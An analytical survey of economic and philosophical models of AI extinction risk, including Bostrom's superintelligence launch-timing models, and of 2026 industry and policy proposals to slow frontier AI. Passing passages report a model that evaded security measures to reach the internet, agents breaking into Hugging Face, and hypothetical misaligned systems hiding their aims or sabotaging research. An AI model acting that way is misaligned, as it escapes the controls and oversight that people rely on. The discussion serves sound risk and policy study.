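Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, the country's yearly output, by limiting their economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending removes the whole risk.

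In practice the money might remove only part of it. The main case in the paper makes these assumptions:

- AI brings a single 1 percent risk of extinction, ten years from now.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the March 2025 version recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

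The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending that share of GDP for ten years would cost nearly 1.6 years' output, or about $134,000 per person, but reducing everyone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the equation uses ten-year periods for spending but single years for the value of life. With both in the same units, optimal spending in the main case would be zero for a 1 percent risk, and the risk would have to be 10 percent to justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP.

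Anyone who accepts the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey therefore still has reason to spend heavily. Some spending could be worthwhile at a 1 percent risk too. The model assumes that even the first dollar buys very little safety, but a neglected field may offer cheap and useful work.

### The Economics of p(doom)

Researchers use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first circulated in 2025, break it down into four probabilities:

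1. *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
2. *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
3. *p*₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned when it does.
4. *p*₄ is the chance that its goals start out right but go wrong later, and nobody can correct them.

Multiplying along the two paths to disaster and adding the results gives

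p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. The takeover is then the source of both the benefit and the danger, as in the strong reading of the second premise. If people could get most of the growth while keeping control, they would have much less reason to accept the risk.

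In the main scenario, a takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, risk aversion is 1.5 and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. A planner acting for humanity would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept AI only if people had at least 196 years first. If the risk kept rising as the economy grew, the planner would never accept AI. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45 percent.

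The limit of 0.28 percent is much stricter than any of Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a far higher value on life. They set utility at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their published results correspond to a starting consumption about 47,000 times that level. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. The higher figure is like valuing each life at roughly $700 million. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and their other assumptions were unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent.

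So the strict limit suits someone who thinks extinction is far worse than ordinary values of life imply. Growiec and Prettner give one reason for this view. A family or a population can make up for individual deaths by having children, which is impossible after extinction, so evolution may have favoured greater caution about risks that everyone shares.

They also calculate what people would pay to remove the danger. Even with logarithmic utility, which makes people more willing to gamble, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. At 30 percent growth, consumption would return to its present level only about seven years after this eightfold cut, so the figure is less absurd than it sounds. The calculation assumes that the payments remove the risk completely and that the growth comes. If the growth didn't come,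 people would be left with an eighth of what they have now.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity invests far too little in AI safety. They cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable.

### One planner and equal shares

In all these calculations, a single planner decides for everyone, and each person receives the same gains. Jones points out that real people would disagree about the gamble because they have different incomes. Most people in the world consume less than half as much as the average American. For someone at half the American average with risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half years of consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American would never switch the AI on, but this poorer person would run it for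 more than five years, accepting a total risk of about 10 percent.

The people who build AI may also be unusually willing to take risks. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that AI entrepreneurs may not share the average person's attitude to risk. He also stresses that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

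The acceptable risk of extinction is lower if the gains are unequal. With risk aversion of 2 and no other source of growth, infinite consumption for everyone justified a 14 percent risk. If only 1 percent of people received it, average utility would rise from 6 to 6.01, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 0.17 percent. The other 99 percent would bear the same risk and gain nothing. Better medicines could spread more widely than profits, which is another reason health benefits matter so much.

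Competition can also lead developers to launch too soon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which a disaster ruins both. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of ruin, in which each developer would lose 100. Ignoring development costs, a planner who counts both developers' losses would launch only if success were worth at least 22, because 0.9 × 22 roughly equals 0.1 × 200. A developer that counted only its own loss would launch at 11, and the race pushes each to launch sooner.

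*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though building the AI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that holds back still faces the danger its rivals create. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and makes disaster more likely if the AI arrives. Firms could therefore take an extinction risk that a single planner would refuse, even if no one misjudges it.

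### When the risk is not fixed

Jones treats the yearly risk as a fixed number. If growth and risk both double, *g*/*d* stays the same, and people reach the same level of consumption with the same total risk in half the time, so speed would do no harm in itself. But if technology runs ahead of the study of its effects, faster growth may leave less time to learn how to make each new system safe, and *d* would then rise by a larger proportion than *g*.

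*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, a post on an effective altruism forum, changes two of the model's assumptions by letting the economy grow 2 percent a year without AI and spreading the risk over time. In one case this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes AI not worth using at all. The post also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI would bring 30 percent growth. The pause is worthwhile only if people are fairly willing to gamble and either discount the future very little or get the larger reduction in risk. This result depends heavily on the assumed 30 percent growth, which makes each month of delay a large loss.

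Faster growth may also be safer in the long run. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which richer societies can afford to spend more on protection. Humanity may now be advanced enough to endanger itself but not rich enough to pay for sufficient safety, so getting through this period quickly could be best. The argument holds only if people spend their new wealth on safety, and competing firms may fail to do so.

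*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions Jones's assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If the superintelligence had reasons to cooperate with them, the extinction risk would be lower than the chance of misalignment.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the risk falls as researchers learn more about safety, and what they learn also protects later models. Gan describes a scenario in which companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts in 18 months. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 75 percent. If a company puts all its computing power into safety research before developing more capable models, the chance falls to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The scenario uses the judgments of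 a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The 8 percent also depends on safety research being productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

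## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery

In Jones's second model, longer lives justify far more extinction risk than extra wealth does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. He expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing, which would prevent most of these deaths. Every year of delay would then lead to more deaths, and he asks how much risk of killing everyone is worth accepting to prevent them.

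### Surgery or Russian roulette

Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, among others, have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play can expect to go on living. Bostrom objects that nobody alive today has that option, because old age or disease will kill anyone who doesn't die of something else first. He responds to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

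Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is, whether a better surgeon may become available and how long the patient can afford to wait.

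Baum's version of Russian roulette already allowed for a player who was ill and had good reason to gamble. For Baum, civilization is in this position only if something else threatens its survival, whereas Bostrom counts each person's ordinary mortality as the illness. But humanity can outlive all its present members, as it has many times before, so the comparison with a dying patient fits individuals much better than it fits the species.

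Bostrom can set this difference aside because he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people whose birth depends on what we do now. Bostrom leaves that view for future work.

### How much risk longer lives would justify

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07 percent a year. Average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

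Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a risk of exactly 97 percent, each person would have a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years, an average of 42 years.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does not stop ageing. If success raised remaining life from 40 to only 60 years, *x* would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67 percent.

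### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more research has made the system safer, so Bostrom uses a second model to find the best launch date. Waiting lowers the risk from AI, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

Suppose that the launch happens after *t* years and that *P* is the remaining chance of disaster at that point. The average person's expected remaining life is then

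40 × (1 − exp(−*t*/40)) + exp(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*) × 1,400.

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow.

For example, if the starting risk is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the risk after one year is 18 percent. The chance of success has then risen from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. But in the model about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, so waiting the whole year gains almost nothing. The best wait is about eight months.

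The following results come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. "Safety progress" is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
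| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the misprint.)

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research barely reduces the risk, people die while waiting and get little safety in return. If it reduces the risk very quickly, a year or two is enough. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates, when each year brings a worthwhile gain but the work takes a long time. But with a starting risk of 99 percent and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

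The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But about 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or only about 0.75 percent, since most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the best wait in the example above rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be a little shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages. Bostrom warns readers not to focus too much on his exact numbers, but this correction also weakens his general conclusion that the best delays are usually short.

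### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom then adds three complications. He discounts the future at 3 percent a year, assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, and includes diminishing returns, meaning that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries.

With discounting alone, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, if the only alternative is never to launch, therefore falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The effect on timing depends heavily on how fast safety improves. The table shows the best waiting time for a starting risk of 50 percent as Bostrom adds the complications one by one.

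| Assumptions | Safety improves 1% a year | Safety improves 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple timing model | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Also doubling quality of life | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Also adding diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

The recommended wait before launch varies little between versions of the model if safety improves by 10 percent a year, but at 1 percent a year it ranges from zero to almost three decades. In the last version, the recommended wait at 1 percent is 4.4 years, after which the launch still has a 48 percent chance of killing everyone.

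Discounting the future can favour either a later or an earlier launch. It favours delay if life after the launch would be merely longer, because the extra years lie far in the future. But if that life would be much better from the first day, an impatient person wants it to start sooner.

Better medicine would also change the best time to launch superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. Most of them could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to wait that long to launch, after safety research had made the risk very low. He doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach most of the world.

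### Priority for the worst-off

People of different ages would also choose different launch dates. In the earlier example of a 20 percent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the same formula implies that someone with 60 years left would do best to wait about four years, while someone with ten years left would want to launch immediately. Bostrom expects people who are sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

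Some philosophers and economists hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch, since the worst-off include the old and the sick. But the conclusion depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is dying before about 70, and years beyond that add little, young people have the stronger claim because they could lose most of a normal life in a failed launch. The best date would then be considerably later.

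Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people undervalue extra years in old age because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about whether they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren in order to live longer.

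### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the actual system and get help from it.

In several of Bostrom's scenarios, safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk per year before AGI exists. Once it exists, the rate jumps to 70 percent a year for about four months and then falls to 25 percent for a further year. Research during these 16 months would cut the risk by almost half, a reduction that would take more than 12 years at the original rate.

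If AGI is five years away in such a scenario, the best pause after building it is about nine months for a starting risk of 20 percent and 1.3 years for 50 percent. If a planner could also speed up development, the best policy at either level of risk would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comparing AGI development to a ship that should hurry to the harbour but dock carefully.

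Bostrom's advice depends on the size of the burst of safety progress, which he assumed. If researchers learn little from the finished system, hurrying towards it has much less value. It could also be too late by the time the system is finished. In his reply to the paper, *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues, much as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its intelligence from people.

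In one of Bostrom's models of imperfect testing, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing disaster fails each test 20 percent of the time, so testing cannot reliably distinguish a risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent. Even these weak tests help, because developers can launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario where tests reduced the danger most, the average risk at launch fell from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. But Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

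### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom does not claim that his models support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and he lists 14 ways in which trying to delay it could make matters worse.

If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving while companies hold back from training new models. Companies could then make a sudden leap when the pause ends, and society would have had less experience with weaker systems.

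A pause might also move research to less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift research from civilian companies to the military, where there is less public oversight. Preventing these shifts would require strict enforcement, which could itself increase the danger of a totalitarian government.

A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if no individual is inconsistent, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer further delay. By the time they grow old, a younger group may have replaced them.

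Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a company ahead of its rivals uses some of its lead to work on safety. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thought the leading companies were only a few months apart, so such a pause would probably be short. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

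A commenter on the forum version of the paper replied that several of these are dangers of a failed pause. A successful worldwide pause would also cover chips and algorithms, and would end only when governments agreed that it was safe to continue or the risk was worth taking. This is a fair reply to the worry about a sudden leap. But a government deciding whether to attempt a pause can't assume it will succeed, so it still has to consider the effects of a partial failure.

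### Future generations

The results depend largely on the choice to count only living people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom showed that from an impersonal standpoint even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions, but they are consistent because they start from different moral views.

Häggström was shocked to see Bostrom, who had done so much to draw attention to extinction risk, publish the case for speed and postpone the other half of the analysis. He calls the stated limitation a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can answer objections to the conclusions by saying that they follow only from one moral view. Policymakers, meanwhile, may remember the comparison with surgery and forget the qualification.

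In the forum discussion, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, all things considered. He regards it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several plausible views each have some influence. He thinks it is useful to work out what each view implies separately, as philosophers often do. This is a reasonable way to study a hard question, but nobody should treat the waiting times as recommendations before considering the other views too.

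Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait before launch. One commenter reran the simple timing model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

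This objection is stronger than a general complaint that the model leaves out future people, because it does not require believing that quadrillions of possible descendants outweigh everyone alive. A small sacrifice by the living is enough to turn a short delay into a long one if safety research makes steady progress in the meantime.

### What the average hides

The 97 percent limit also depends on treating life expectancy as the thing to maximise. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can mean the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone dies. A commenter used this to describe a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the survivors another 1,400 years. Average remaining life again rises from 40 to 42 years, but few people would think this justifies killing about eight billion others.

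The commenter then argued that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future. The survivors of the second offer could have children and rebuild, whereas the original gamble carries a 97 percent chance that nobody survives.

Bostrom answered that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below that level, and his later models include diminishing returns for this reason. He also thinks that deliberately killing a random part of the population could be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not. Both replies are sound, but they do not entirely remove the problem, because under one of his later models launching is still the best choice at a 48 percent chance of killing everyone.

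Radical life extension is an assumption too. Bostrom said in the discussion that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that people could gain life expectancy even at quite high levels of risk. The figure is so large that even a small chance of reaching it has a large effect on the result. If a successful superintelligence has only a one in ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and people otherwise get their usual 40, the average after a successful launch is 176 years. In the simple model, launching then still raises life expectancy at a risk of up to 77 percent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the limit falls to about 25 percent.

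The treatments would also have to reach nearly everyone. Another commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received them. Their extra centuries, averaged over 8.3 billion people, would add about four hours of remaining life per person, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to almost zero.

Other critics argued that ordinary medical research or narrower kinds of AI could extend people's lives without the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to superintelligence, but noted that such progress had been slow so far. His tables show what would happen if death rates fell before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. This likelihood matters because the comparison with surgery is most persuasive when there is no other treatment.

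In the models, immediate death is also the worst possible result. One commenter feared that a few powerful people could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such an outcome is at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than the formula gives.

### What living people want

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people care about besides living longer, such as their children having happy lives and the world not ending. This objection applies even if future people have no moral weight of their own, because the person who hopes for grandchildren, for example, is already alive.

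Bostrom considered concern for relatives and thought its effects might roughly cancel out. An old person may favour delay for the sake of a grandchild with many years ahead, but a young person may favour speed for the sake of a dying parent. This argument covers relatives who are already alive but not the wish for humanity to continue, which he said belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

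Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was harsher, calling it "deeply sociopathic" to treat extinction as acceptable as long as everyone now alive does well on average. He said that no society makes decisions that way. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

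Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today than on future generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. Habryka agreed that people care less about the distant future, but said this was very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. So the public may care less about humanity's long-term future than Habryka thinks, but the finding does not show that people would trade that future for longer lives.

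Häggström thinks an average person would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess, but it fits Bostrom's observation that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence. Kulveit similarly objects that the paper puts a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom answers that one can analyse the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it, and that the analysis might help the patient choose.

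## Proposals of 2026 to slow frontier AI

Most of the 2026 proposals concern pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI by a pause, a limit on computing power or a cap on risk. Bostrom worked out the best date to launch superintelligence on the assumption that somebody could choose it. But in July 2026, more than a thousand people who work on frontier AI told the US government that nobody yet had the tools to control the pace, and asked for help in developing them. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some of their own work.

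### The letter, the essays and the pauses

DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* reports that in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued for a temporary pause or slowdown in frontier AI development to give governments and safety researchers time to build safeguards.

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 initial signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The Decoder's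 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a pause.

The signatories turned to a government because they thought competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by carrying on. The letter therefore describes AI as a runaway technology in that no single party can stop it.

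In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up, and added that "progress will still seem fast". He called for this slowdown even though he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

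Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

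Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Researchers may still use the model for security and safety work once Anthropic has checked that it is safe to use internally (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He considers a complete halt hard to achieve and undesirable. He wants a federal law built on five principles, which Mynavi News sets out:

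1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and the authorities can block training or use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with almost the same access as employees.
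4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities can stop a company that falls short of them.

Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal. They want limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. They argue that people who can no longer understand an AI system's decisions could lose control of it, even if it was designed to obey. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that they also proposed shared safety standards, which would keep a careful company from losing out to a faster one.

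Anthropic's delay is modest. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a complete six-week halt would forgo about 27 percent growth in that length, and Anthropic's halt is only partial. The two-week wait is also much shorter than the period Amodei wants the law to require.

Anthropic competes at the frontier partly so that its good practices will spread to other companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that competing there also encourages those companies to go faster, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a short delay followed by a return to the race changes little.

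### The opposition and the position in December

President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). His government preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, leading technology companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

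The administration opposed a general slowdown, but it had already restricted particular models on security grounds. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to postpone one of its own models. His argument is reasonable if the danger lies in releasing a faulty product, since a company has its own reasons to avoid that. It does not address dangers that arise during training or internal use, or the possibility that a company decides not to wait.

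Other critics doubt that the danger is serious enough to justify a pause. In 2023 an open letter from the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years later humans are still around and US unemployment is only 4.3 percent. It is fair to hold people to their predictions, but surviving the systems of 2023 is weak evidence that much more capable ones are safe. The article also appeared a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

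At the start of December 2026, companies' pauses in AI training were voluntary. Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's thresholds were still proposals. Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and found that calls for new restrictions were growing. But Congress was also debating whether a federal law should override state rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

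### Four ways to set the pace

The most detailed American plan was *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used. The plan appeared a week after the employees' letter, describes its ideas as tentative, and gives four options.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
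| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies may keep their best code out of research they must publish |
| Delay the use of new models in AI research | Researchers use only models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide which tasks count as AI research |
| Cap the risk | Each company adds less than 1% existential risk a month | Nobody can measure the risk directly |

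The second option requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and much research is both. A company that used this share of its computing power for capability research would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of the third option. The delay gives people time to examine a model before the model can sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals. The rule should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because if they are right, it would slow progress very little.

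The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option, a cap on risk, the best in principle. It rewards a company for any change that makes its work safer, including a less efficient but safer design, and it lets progress continue when there is good evidence of safety. But the assessors would need to be competent and able to resist pressure from the companies. A government could also use their subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a rule that sets the same computing shares for everyone.

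The example cap is also very high. If three companies each add 1 percent a month, the combined hazard rate is about 3 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe within 17 months is

1 − exp(−0.03 × 17) = 40 percent.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and contrasts its cap with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose the higher figure because, in its example, a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and the United States could lower that risk only to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China.

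### When a better technology should arrive more slowly

These proposals all assume that extra time does more good than harm, even counting the deaths that Bostrom attributes to delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that a technology's higher productivity can make waiting easier rather than harder to justify if the harm grows along with productivity and people learn about the danger over time.

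A simplified example shows why. A country can adopt a new technology now or in ten years. Adopting it now adds 10 units of output over the decade. There is a one in ten chance that the technology has a hidden flaw, which will become known by the end of the decade. If the country has adopted the technology by then, the flaw does irreversible damage equal to the technology's output at that time. If the country has waited, it can reject the technology.

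Suppose the technology will be producing 50 units by then. The expected damage from adopting early is 0.1 × 50, or 5 units, less than the 10 units gained, so the country should adopt now. If the technology improves faster and will be producing 200 units, the expected damage is 20 units, so the country should wait. It loses only the early gain of 10 units, because it can still adopt the much better technology later if there is no flaw.

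The argument fails if either assumption is false. If the damage were 50 units no matter how productive the technology became, faster improvement would be no reason to delay. Waiting would also be pointless if people could discover the flaw only by using the technology widely, as Collingridge thought was usually the case.

In the full model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax on the technology helps but is generally not enough, since the risk differs between sectors.

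### State hazard and step hazard

Whether waiting makes frontier AI safer depends on where the danger comes from. Bostrom distinguished two sources in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having a model in use and builds up with every month the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far the frontier moves.

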